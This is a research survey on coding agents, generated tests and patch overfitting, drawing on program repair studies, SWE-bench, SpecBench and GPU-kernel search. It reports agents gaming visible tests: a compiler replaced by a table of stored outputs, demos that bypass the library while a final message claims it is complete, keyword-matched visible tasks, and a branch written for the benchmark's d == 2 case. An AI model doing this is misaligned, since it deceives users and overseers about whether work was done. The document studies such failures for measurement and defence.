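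During its own training, the repair agent received feedback from one official fail-to-pass test per issue. Its reward depended on that visible test and on the full official suite.

| Result for the repair agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable patch, or a forbidden change to the tests | 0 |
| Visible test fails | 0.1 |
| Visible test passes, but the full suite doesn't | 0.2 |
| Both pass after at least one revision | 1.0 |
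| Both pass with the first patch | 1.5 |

A patch that passes only the visible test earns a fifth of the reward for a correct revision. A correct first patch earns a bonus, to discourage the agent from submitting a careless draft and waiting for feedback. With the bonus, the trained agent resolved 68.3% of issues with its first patch and 72.6% after revision. Without it, the rates were 66.4% and 71.4%.

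Training with model-written tests instead of the official test reduced the final score from 72.6% to 70.9%. In that setup, a correct patch earned a reward of only 0.1 if a faulty test rejected it. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that gaps in model-written tests also let wrong patches pass its reward check during reinforcement learning.

### How much of the gain comes from the tests?

The two trained agents together resolved 72.6% of issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent without a test. But 7.1 of those points came from training the repair agent, which resolved 68.3% before it received test feedback. The test agent's feedback added the other 4.3.

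*ExecCritic* acknowledges that those gains are not compute-matched. The full system used extra computation to write tests and revise patches, and the researchers didn't compare it with a second independent attempt on the same compute budget. On short programs, repair often lost its advantage in that comparison. The comparison between test sources is more reliable because each repair agent had the same revision limits whichever model wrote the test.

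The experiments also don't show how much the separation itself contributed, because they don't include a version in which the repair agent writes and freezes a test under the same rules. Two agents can use the same model and still benefit. When GPT-5.6 wrote both the tests and the patches, the resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%, so any misreadings that its two roles shared were evidently not common enough to cancel the benefit.

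On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger changes, the same arrangement barely helped. GPT-5.6 resolved 61.6% of issues without a supplied test, 62.3% with a generated test and 73.4% with feedback from the official tests. The researchers suggest that a single generated test covers too little of each task. Each submission by the test agent targets one behaviour, while Pro tasks have 14.4 fail-to-pass tests on average, compared with 3.0 for Verified.

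### Working out the answer before writing the test

In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to improve coverage by making the agent reason about its tests before writing them. Their scaffold, DeskCheck, is named after the practice of tracing a program by hand, and at several stages it requires the model to work through what the code would do on particular inputs. Before writing the final tests, the model lists unusual inputs and works out the expected output for each.

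One SWE-bench Pro task called for a function that recognises formats other than books. An agent running MiniMax-M3 in mini-SWE-agent wrote this:

```python
def is_nonbook(binding, nonbooks):
    return any(word in binding for word in nonbooks)
```

The agent tested its function on "DVD", "Audiobook", "paperback" and "Hardcover", and the function gave the right answer each time. The hidden tests also included "dvd" and "audio cassette" in lower case, which the function missed. All four of the agent's inputs used the capitalisation it had in mind when it wrote the code. With DeskCheck, the same model added "dvd" to its tests, saw the failure and fixed the function.

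Liu and colleagues removed all the explicit reasoning steps and then restored them one at a time to find out which stages mattered. They used MiniMax-M3 on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and every version still wrote and ran tests.

| Reasoning restored, cumulatively | Resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Finding the fault | 56% |
| Checking the first patch | 58% |
| Checking the patch against each requirement | 61% |
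| Working out inputs and expected outputs before writing tests | 68% |

The last step gave the largest gain, but seven tasks out of 100 is a small difference, and the researchers restored the steps in only one order. The evidence for the full system is stronger. On all 731 tasks, DeskCheck raised MiniMax-M3's resolved rate from 54.7% to 65.3%, and two other models gained 6.3 and 8.3 points. DeskCheck added an average of $0.14 to the cost of each task.

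These results suggest another reason why generated tests added so little for GPT-5.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Three evaluators read DeskCheck's patches for 234 tasks that both DeskCheck and mini-SWE-agent had failed with MiniMax-M3, and judged 94 patches correct according to the issue. Some of the hidden tests called functions by names that appeared only in the developers' fix. A test agent working from the issue cannot know these names, although feedback from the official tests can reveal them to a repair agent.

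## Does revising a patch until a test passes make it fit only that test?

A wrong test can lead a repair agent to break correct code, as happened with the weaker test agent in *ExecCritic*. Even with a correct test, the agent may revise its patch until that test passes and leave other cases of the same bug unfixed. Researchers had measured this problem in automated program repair well before language models could write patches.

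### Program repair before language models

GenProg, one of the best-known early tools, took a C program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It made random edits around the lines the failing tests ran, either deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the program. It ran the tests on each edited version, favoured the versions that passed more of them, and stopped when one passed them all or time ran out. GenProg had no description of what the program was for, so the tests were its only specification.

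In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) called a patch "plausible" if it passes every test used in the search, even if it is incorrect. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. Many of the reported patches weren't even plausible, because some test scripts checked only that the program had exited normally. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality.

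To test how well deletion alone could work, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only deletes code. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. They also added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced no patches, so the better tests had blocked the wrong patches without helping GenProg find correct ones.

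In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with a second test suite, the design that SpecBench now applies to whole projects. They collected 998 faulty student programs from six assignments. For each assignment, the instructor had written one suite from the requirements, and the researchers generated another from a reference solution. One suite guided the repair and the other graded it. The median GenProg patch passed all of the instructor's tests that guided it but only 75% of the generated ones. (This is the share of tests that a typical patch passes, and it doesn't mean that 75% of patches were correct.)

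One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program returned nothing for some inputs, and GenProg, guided this time by the six generated tests, added this rule:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The rule is wrong, but the six tests don't reveal this because only one of them, `med(2, 0, 1)`, has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. The patched program passed all six tests but returned 8 instead of 6 for `med(6, 2, 8)`. It passed five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the faulty original.

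The students overfitted too. While they worked, they could see only how many of the instructor's tests their program passed. Their final programs still often failed the generated tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' patches and the tools'. Evidently, hiding what a test contains doesn't guarantee code that works on cases the test doesn't cover.

Later studies usually reported the share of plausible patches that were wrong. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) cites rates of 73% to 81% on two sets of C programs, and 92% to 98% for the three tools that Qi and colleagues examined. Earlier researchers had judged 381 (60%) of the paper's own collection of 638 patches for Java bugs to be wrong. Such judgements can be unreliable. Three tools produced the same patch for one bug, and the three teams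 classed it as correct, overfitting and unknown.

### Why a search finds wrong patches

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, counted the patches that two tools, SPR and Prophet, could generate for 69 real bugs. For 45 of the bugs, the tools could not generate a correct patch. For most of the others, they could generate only one. Wrong patches that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one. The ratio was only tens to one for PHP, whose test suite was at least ten times as large as any other project's.

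Suppose that K correct patches and W wrong ones pass the tests. If a search stops at the first passing patch and has no way to prefer one over another, the chance that it stops at a correct patch is

K / (K + W).

If one correct patch and 300 wrong ones pass the tests, about 0.3% of the passing patches are correct. Long and Rinard found that widening the search by allowing more kinds of edits made correct patches possible for more bugs, but the tools often found fewer correct patches because wrong ones turned up first or the search ran out of time.

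Prophet did much better than GenProg because it ranked its candidates by features of successful human patches. For 15 bugs, its first patch that passed the tests was correct. A language model has a similar advantage because it uses the issue description and tends to write code like that written by people. This makes far more of its patches correct before any test has run, but the tests still can't distinguish a correct patch from a wrong one that passes. *DebugRepair* (2026) has a language model revise a patch until it passes the suite, then has it write alternatives because the first may have overfitted.

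*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways an overfitted patch can be wrong, incomplete fixing and regression introduction. In the `highest` example, handling `[]` but not an empty tuple is an incomplete fix, while starting `best` at 0 introduces a regression for negative numbers. Yu and colleagues generated extra tests from the behaviour of the unrepaired program. These tests reduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but did little for incomplete fixes, because their expected outputs came from a program that is wrong on the inputs the bug affects.

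### A revised patch for Django

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, looked for the same problem in patches written by language models. For each of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, one existing tool, Agentless, wrote a patch, and another, e-Otter++, wrote a test from the issue and the original code. The researchers ran the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and again with GPT-4o, and counted a patch as overfitting if it passed the generated test but failed an official test of either new or existing behaviour.

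Their example comes from Django's admin pages, which can display a field holding JSON, a text format for data. JSON puts text in double quotes. According to the issue, a read-only field containing `{"foo": "bar"}` appeared as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, which is Python's notation. The first patch passed the value to a method called `prepare_value` and returned the result. The generated test stored `{"foo": "bar"}` and expected to get it back with double quotes, and the patch failed. The revised version was:

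```python
elif isinstance(field, JSONField):
    try:
        return json.dumps(value)
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
        return empty_value_display
```

The first line selects JSON fields, and `json.dumps` turns the value into JSON text. If the value can't be written as JSON, the last two lines return the placeholder that Django displays for an empty field. This version passes the generated test. The official test tries four other values:

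| Value in the field | Expected display | Display with the revised patch |
|---|---|---|
| `{'a': {'b': 'c'}}` | `{"a": {"b": "c"}}` | as expected |
| `['a', 'b']` | `["a", "b"]` | as expected |
| `'a'` | `"a"` | as expected |
| `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | the placeholder for an empty field |

The last value uses a pair, `('a', 'b')`, as a key, which JSON doesn't allow. `json.dumps` raises an error, so the patch makes the field look empty even though it contains data. The official test expects the value in Python's notation instead.

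This is a mild case of overfitting because the patch applies a general rule and the issue doesn't mention values that JSON can't represent. The first patch had failed on the value in the issue, so the revision improved the code even though it left one case wrong.

### How the loop revises a patch

The refinement loop first runs the generated test on the original and patched code. If the test fails on the original code and passes on the patched code, the loop stops and leaves the patch unchanged. Otherwise, a model acting as critic reads both logs, the test and the functions that the patch changed, and decides whether to change the code or the test. A model then makes the change. Its prompt also includes the line suspected of causing the bug, the relevant line of the issue, and any other function it has requested. The loop runs at most 15 times.

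When a change doesn't produce the desired result, the loop keeps it only if it raises this score:

reward = ⅓ · (test fails on the original code) + ⅓ · (test passes on the patched code) + ⅓ · coverage.

The first two terms are 0 or 1. Coverage is the share of the deleted and added lines that the test runs. The reward is used only to choose between versions, not to train a model.

Suppose the test fails on both versions of the code and runs four of the five changed lines. The reward is ⅓ + 0 + 0.8/3 = 0.6. If the next revision still fails but the test runs all of its changed lines, the reward rises to 0.67 and the loop keeps the revision. A line that handles a case the test doesn't cover lowers the score, so the loop may favour a narrower patch. Ahmed and colleagues raise a similar concern that the coverage term may push patches towards the path the test takes.

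### More passing patches, few more fixes

| Model and stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Resolved | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before refinement | 229 | 179 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after | 251 | 187 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before refinement | 176 | 118 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after | 198 | 127 | 71 (35.9%) |

The loop didn't change patches that already passed, so the whole increase comes from the newly passing ones. With Claude, 220 issues entered the loop and 22 ended with a patch that passed its test, but 14 of those patches failed the official tests. With GPT-4o, 13 of the 22 newly passing patches failed the official tests.

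The other eight Claude patches overstate the benefit because one of those issues already had a patch that passed the official test before refinement, and two further issues went from resolved to unresolved. The loop therefore produced a net gain of five resolved issues out of 449, even though the overfitting rate also rose.

For three of Claude's 22 newly passing patches, the loop had changed only the test. Revision therefore can't have made those three overfit, though Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many of them failed the official tests.

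The official tests also miss mistakes. *SWE-Proof* (2026) evaluates patches with machine-checked proofs and reports that about a quarter of those that pass every hidden test are still flawed. So the true share of wrong patches may be higher than these overfitting rates, although the Django example shows that an official test can also require behavior that the issue didn't describe.

### Hiding the test from the model

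Ahmed and colleagues then tried to reduce overfitting by giving the model less information. In one version, the model saw only the additional information about the bug and whether the test had passed. In another, it saw only whether the test had passed. The table shows how many of the newly passing patches failed the official tests.

| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
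| Test and additional information | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| Additional information, test hidden | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Neither | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

These samples are too small to rank the three versions. The 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 80% for 14 of 22, and about 33% to 79% for 8 of 14. With only 14 patches, a different result on one would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

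The counts suggest that models with less information got fewer patches past the generated test, both correct and incorrect. Between the first row and the last, the number of newly passing patches that were correct fell from eight to six for Claude and from nine to five for GPT-4o, though these are only a handful of cases. The experiment shows more clearly that hiding the test did not eliminate overfitting, since in all six conditions more than half of the newly passing patches failed the official tests.

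### Revealing the official tests

In a limit study, the researchers replaced the generated tests with the official tests of the new behaviour. Among the patches that passed these tests, 13 of the 223 written with Claude (5.8%) and 22 of the 194 written with GPT-4o (11.3%) failed a regression test.

These rates are not comparable with the earlier 25.5% and 35.9% because, as with TDFlow, the tests of the new behaviour were both visible and used for grading. A patch could therefore count as overfitting only if it broke existing behaviour.

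The official tests helped surprisingly little. Ahmed and colleagues report that the number of issues resolved with Claude rose from 229 to 243, about three percentage points, but their results table lists only 210, so the exact gain is uncertain. By contrast, Han and colleagues' TDFlow resolved 94.3% of issues with the official tests. TDFlow used a stronger model, GPT-5, and searched the repository again in each round. Ahmed and colleagues' loop worked mainly on functions that the first patch had already changed, so even a perfect test might not have helped if that patch was in the wrong place.

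### Does refinement cause overfitting, or are the remaining issues harder?

The overfitting rate among Claude's newly passing patches was 63.6%, almost three times the 21.8% among its first patches. Refinement may not be the cause, because only issues whose first patch had failed the generated test entered the loop. Those issues were probably harder, or had worse tests, and could have produced more overfitted patches under any method. Refinement could still have contributed, because a model that reads a failed test may write code for that test.

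An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy issues and 100 hard ones, writing a fresh patch on every attempt and never seeing a test result. On an easy issue, 80% of patches are correct and another 10% are wrong but pass the generated test. On a hard issue, the figures are 5% and 15%. For simplicity, assume that every correct patch passes.

| | First attempt | Second attempt, on issues that failed the first |
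|---|---|---|
| Issues attempted | 100 easy, 100 hard | 10 easy, 80 hard |
| Correct patches | 80 + 5 = 85 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Wrong patches that pass | 10 + 15 = 25 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Overfitting rate | 25 of 110 (23%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The rate more than doubles even though the model has learned nothing from the tests. Ahmed and colleagues cite a real case of overfitting without revision, in which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan repeatedly generated short programs until one passed the visible tests.

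With Claude, two issues went from resolved to unresolved after refinement, which is some direct evidence that refinement does harm. To find out whether it also explains the high overfitting rate, researchers would need to sample fresh patches for the same 220 issues and keep the first one for each issue that passes the generated test. If refinement causes overfitting, the refined patches should fail the official tests more often than the fresh ones, particularly on issues where both methods produced a patch that passed the generated test. If the issues are simply harder, the two failure rates should be similar.

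Ahmed and colleagues didn't run this comparison. İşcan ran a similar one on short programs with very small models. Among programs that passed the visible tests, those the models wrote after reading failures were, if anything, more likely to pass the hidden tests than fresh ones.

### Evidence from newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are long out of date, and direct replications on newer models seem to be missing. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), where a GPT-5-mini agent attempted the same issues with and without a generated test. Comparing results on the same issues removes the selection effect.

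The researchers sorted the tests by running them on the developers' fix and on deliberately wrong variants of it. A test is misaligned if the developers' fix fails it. If the fix passes, the test is lax when at least a fifth of the wrong variants that fail the official tests also pass, and rigorous when fewer do.

| Type of test | Issue-test pairs | Resolved without the test | Resolved with it | Change (points) |
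|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

Giving the agent misaligned tests lowered the resolved rate by just 3.6 points. With tests provided, the rate was 35 points lower for issues with misaligned tests than for those with rigorous ones, but the issues with misaligned tests were much harder even when the agent didn't have the test. Lax tests, which seem the most likely to encourage overfitting, had no effect on average. These results are evidence against a large harmful effect from providing tests, though the agent had each test from the start and didn't enter a refinement loop after a failure.

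An agent can still stop too soon if its test is too lax. When GPT-5-mini wrote both the patch and the test, it left 166 of 433 issues unresolved. In 80 of these, the test correctly failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, but it also passed on the agent's wrong patch. In the other 86, or 19.9% of all issues, both the patch and the test were wrong. If the two kinds of error were independent, the expected rate would be 10.6%. The researchers suggest that the model misread the issue in the same way when writing both, but hard issues would also produce more errors of both kinds.

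Their remedy, CoHarden, makes the test stricter as the agent revises the patch. The agent first writes a test, then a patch that passes it. Next, a model writes up to 12 wrong variants of the patch. If any variant passes, the test is missing a check, so the agent tightens the test and updates the patch, for up to five rounds. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the resolved rate from 61.4% to 69.4%, while ordinary self-refinement with a matched budget reached 63.8%. The rate also rose from 70.0% to 76.2% with GPT-5.4 and from 70.8% to 78.7% with Claude Opus 4.5. Repeated revision therefore doesn't have to make a patch fit only one test, at least when each round also includes a search for wrong patches that the test would accept.

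## Does overfitting grow with longer tasks and more rounds of testing?

An agent that builds a whole program may write tens of thousands of lines and run the same visible tests dozens of times. Nobody is likely to read all that code, so the test results may be the only check on it. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure how far those results can be trusted.

### Thirty systems built against a visible suite

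In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, an agent must build a working system. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking a single feature.

The hidden tests, 93 per task on average, combine features. For a SQL database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The agent is told in the specification that users will combine features. The reference version passes both suites, so each task is possible.

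Zhao and colleagues score each finished program by its visible-hidden gap, the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of hidden ones.

The experiment covered about 2,000 runs with three agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve the code, ran the visible tests, and chose which version to continue from. The Linear strategy always continued from the latest version. Autoresearch kept the version with the best visible score, and AIDE explored a branching tree of versions, usually expanding the best one.

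Almost every combination of agent and strategy passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap.

The gap was also larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points (28 in their abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. That is a rise of about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test but no hidden ones.

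However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Longer tasks also have no more visible tests than short ones, so they have about one per thousand lines, compared with about ten for short tasks. Most of the short tasks are in Python, while the long ones are all in C or Go. The gap may therefore grow because the tests cover less of the program or because the work is harder, rather than because the agent spends longer trying to pass the tests.

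Zhao and colleagues found that more search didn't remove the gap. Averaged over the middle half of runs, it didn't reach zero at any step, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The 90th percentile of the gap stayed high throughout and often increased.

### The compiler that stored its answers

One task is to write a C compiler, which turns C source code into a program a computer can run. In one run under AIDE, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looked up the source code it received in this table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

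This is special-casing on the scale of a whole project. AIDE's search then made the problem worse because it selected by visible score and so chose the table over the real compiler.

Such exploits were rare. When Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs, they more often found features that worked alone but not together. One SQL database had separate code for joining and grouping. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because the grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, but their measure still counts it as reward hacking.

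### Gaming the tests or reaching the limit of ability?

The agent that wrote that database may have been unable to write a better one. Combined features are harder to get right than single ones, so a gap can appear even if the visible tests had no influence on the code.

Suppose an agent never sees a test and writes a program in which every feature works alone, but any given pair of features works together only 90% of the time. Tests of single features always pass. A test that combines three features involves three pairs, so it passes 0.9³ = 73% of the time, a gap of 27 points. A test that combines five features involves ten pairs and passes 35% of the time, a gap of 65 points. If larger systems have more features that interact, the gap will grow with size too. Lack of ability would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps.

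No SpecBench run withheld the visible test suite, but a control condition that did could separate the two explanations. Agents would build the same systems from the specification alone, and researchers would score the results on both suites. If the gap were just as large, the visible tests couldn't have caused it.

The closest thing to a control is a test of Claude's C Compiler, 186,000 lines of code that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers never used SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for AIDE runs on the same task. But this isn't a clean control, because the developers had used the GCC torture tests, which are the source of 150 of the 299 hidden tests.

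The compiler's failures show how a test suite can shape a program. Nearly all of them came from 61 hidden tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid code. For instance, Claude's compiler accepted a program that declared the same variable twice. The torture tests contain only valid programs, so passing them never required the compiler to reject anything.

### The same task with and without the tests

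*Building to the Test* makes the comparison that SpecBench lacks, though on only one task. Researchers at Microsoft asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table, a web component with sorting, selection and resizing, as a reusable library for the Angular framework. The specification was the source code of the original, which was written for another framework, React. The researchers graded the result with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser.

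The agent ran with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, three times each in three conditions. In the first, it had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and verdict, but its instructions were to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, an instruction to fix whatever failed replaced that warning, and the agent could stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

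A browser test needs a page to click on, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. The researchers checked whether the demo actually used the library for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Condition | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
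| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without warning | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

The agents failed in opposite ways. Without the tests, they delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They had written their own unit tests, which never tried the table in a browser. With the tests, they reached nearly perfect scores, but in seven runs the demo did at least some of the library's work itself. It might keep its own list of selected rows, for example, while the library's selection code sat unused or didn't exist. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library at all, and its final message still listed the library's components as complete. (The run that scored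 161 never used the tests, and it delivered a real but incomplete library.)

To confirm that the demo really didn't use the code it appeared to ignore, the researchers replaced the library's methods with empty ones and reran the tests. If the demo relied on the library, some tests should now fail. In one Claude run, the number of resizing tests that passed fell from 29 to 17. A GPT-5.5 run that had also passed all 29 still passed them all. Test results didn't change for any of the 12 functions that the library contained but the demo appeared to ignore, whereas all three functions that the demo appeared to use passed fewer tests.

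The same models built working libraries without access to the tests, so access changed what they built, and lack of ability can't explain the bypassed libraries. Access also helped. Four Claude runs with access passed all 222 tests while fully using the library, at least 33 more tests than any run without access.

The comparison is limited because agents with the tests also had to build a demo, which gave them another place to put the code, and they worked much longer (65 to 221 minutes for Claude, compared with 17 to 27 without the tests). Because the agents could run all 222 tests, the scores also don't show whether the finished tables would pass other tests. The study does show that an agent can pass accurate tests without delivering what the user asked for, which is a different failure from test overfitting.

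### Two examples and six hidden cases

A second comparison favours visible tests. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The builder usually gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work for feedback on those examples, and the researchers then run the finished agent on six hidden cases. A language model scores each result out of 100 against criteria drawn from the requirement.

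On two of these tasks, the researchers varied the number of examples and ran the builder three times at each setting. With no examples, the finished agents averaged 0.0 on hidden cases for PDF translation and 4.2 for turning documents into slides. With two examples, they averaged 34.3 and 33.5. With four, they averaged 33.2 and 15.2, so the extra two didn't help. The exact figures are uncertain with so few runs, but the builder with no examples also had no feedback and produced almost nothing that worked.

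A high score on the visible cases was a poor predictor of success on the hidden ones. In the main experiment, five models made 50 attempts to create a new agent across ten tasks. Eleven attempts finished with at least 90 on the visible cases, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 attempts.

One of the eleven had hard-coded its two examples. For the others, overfitting is only one possible explanation. The hidden cases deliberately test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so failures may reflect limited ability instead, as with SpecBench. Many of the finished agents were also fragile. Across the creation tasks, 58% of the hidden runs that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

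### What happens over many rounds

AgentSWE's five optimisation tasks avoid the difference in difficulty because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. In each task, the builder starts with a working agent and tries to raise its score on a benchmark. The version with the best visible score gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones.

Luck can produce part of such a difference. If five versions of an agent are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of completing any of 20 visible tasks, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of the five will score, on average, about 13 points above its true level, even if no version contains code written for the tests. The best of 50 would score about 25 points too high. More rounds increase this error because they produce more versions to choose from,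 while more visible tasks reduce it. With 200 tasks, the best of five would score about 4 points too high.

But Wang and colleagues also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 optimisation runs. On PinchBench, a set of office and research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that recognised the visible kinds of task by keyword and followed prepared instructions for each. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 points on the hidden ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

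Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, examined how this kind of code appears during a search. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, in 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model proposed a new kernel, and the search kept it only if it was correct and scored higher on the visible configurations (settings such as problem size and data type). After the search, Gallego ran the winning kernel on a hidden configuration.

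In 53 runs, the winner beat the original kernel by at least 5% on the visible configurations. In 16 of these runs, the gain did not carry over to the hidden configuration. Gallego read the code and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause | Runs | Example | Visible speed, relative to the original | Hidden speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned only for the tested configurations | 9 | Claude Opus 4.7, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
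| Errors in code that the tests never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different proof step | 36.5× | wrong answer |
| A method suited to the tested sizes or data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting values into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room to go faster on the hidden configuration | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a number transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

The kernel in the first row handles polynomials and reads their degree, d, at run time. Every visible configuration had d = 2. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 added a much faster method that ran only `if (d == 2u)` and described this as "the benchmark case". Other degrees used general code, whose speed the visible tests didn't measure. On the hidden configuration, which had d = 3, the kernel gave the right answer but ran 10% slower than the original. Gallego calls this a fingerprint because the program recognises the test configuration from its settings.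 The instructions forbade hard-coding such values, but the code technically complied because it read d before branching on it.

The kernels got worse on the hidden configuration when a round introduced a fingerprint, not steadily with each round. For three runs, Gallego later measured every winning version on that configuration. Visible and hidden speed moved together until a fingerprint appeared. After that, visible speed kept rising, while the hidden result became slower than the original or wrong. The search kept these versions because it measured only the visible improvement.

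The 30% failure rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44%. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each model once per task. When he repeated three of the Claude runs, the proof step in the table was again slower than the original on the hidden configuration, this time with a different fingerprint.

An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, also on GPU kernels, is weak evidence that agents increasingly exploit the tests over extra rounds, although the effect appears much clearer there. The share of tasks on which a kernel ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a full model rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Only tasks with a faster kernel can be counted, so the share can grow simply because more kernels become faster. A genuinely faster kernel may also make no measurable difference to training if it accounts for little of the total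 time.

### Improvements that held on new cases

In Gallego's experiment, 37 of the 53 gains transferred. On one cryptographic task, successful kernels ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the original even though the hidden configuration used a different number system. Four of the 37 gains deserve less credit, which leaves 33. In those four cases, the task description had accidentally disclosed the hidden configuration and the model had written special code for it. A follow-up experiment linked such code to the disclosure.

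The best evidence that repeated testing can produce general improvements comes from *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents existing programs for hard planning problems and asked for better ones. Codex with GPT-6 Astra worked on the first and last problems in the table below, while agents using Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on all four.

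During development, an agent could run its program on a set of visible problems and see the results. A separate checker verified that each solution was valid. The researchers then froze the chosen program and ran it on hidden problems. The table shows how far solutions fell short of the best known ones, except for glass cutting, where it shows the share of glass wasted. Lower numbers are better for both measures.

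| Problem | Original, visible | Improved, visible | Original, hidden | Improved, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 3.00% | 0.98–1.66% | 2.05% | 0.45–1.08% |
| Cutting glass | 5.96% | 5.86–5.92% | 5.34% | 5.19–5.32% |
| Loading trucks | 1.04% | 0.08–0.91% | 0.42% | −0.29–0.27% |
| Finding the shortest tour of many cities | 0.371% | 0.003–0.008% | 2.241% | 0.014–0.073% |

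Every improved program also did better than the original on the hidden problems. The scheduling result is especially convincing because the hidden problems were larger, with 300 to 800 jobs compared with 100 or 200 in the visible ones. The negative figure for trucks means one program beat the best results from the contest that supplied the problems. The gains in glass cutting were small, and the GLM-5.3 program often used more memory than the rules allowed.

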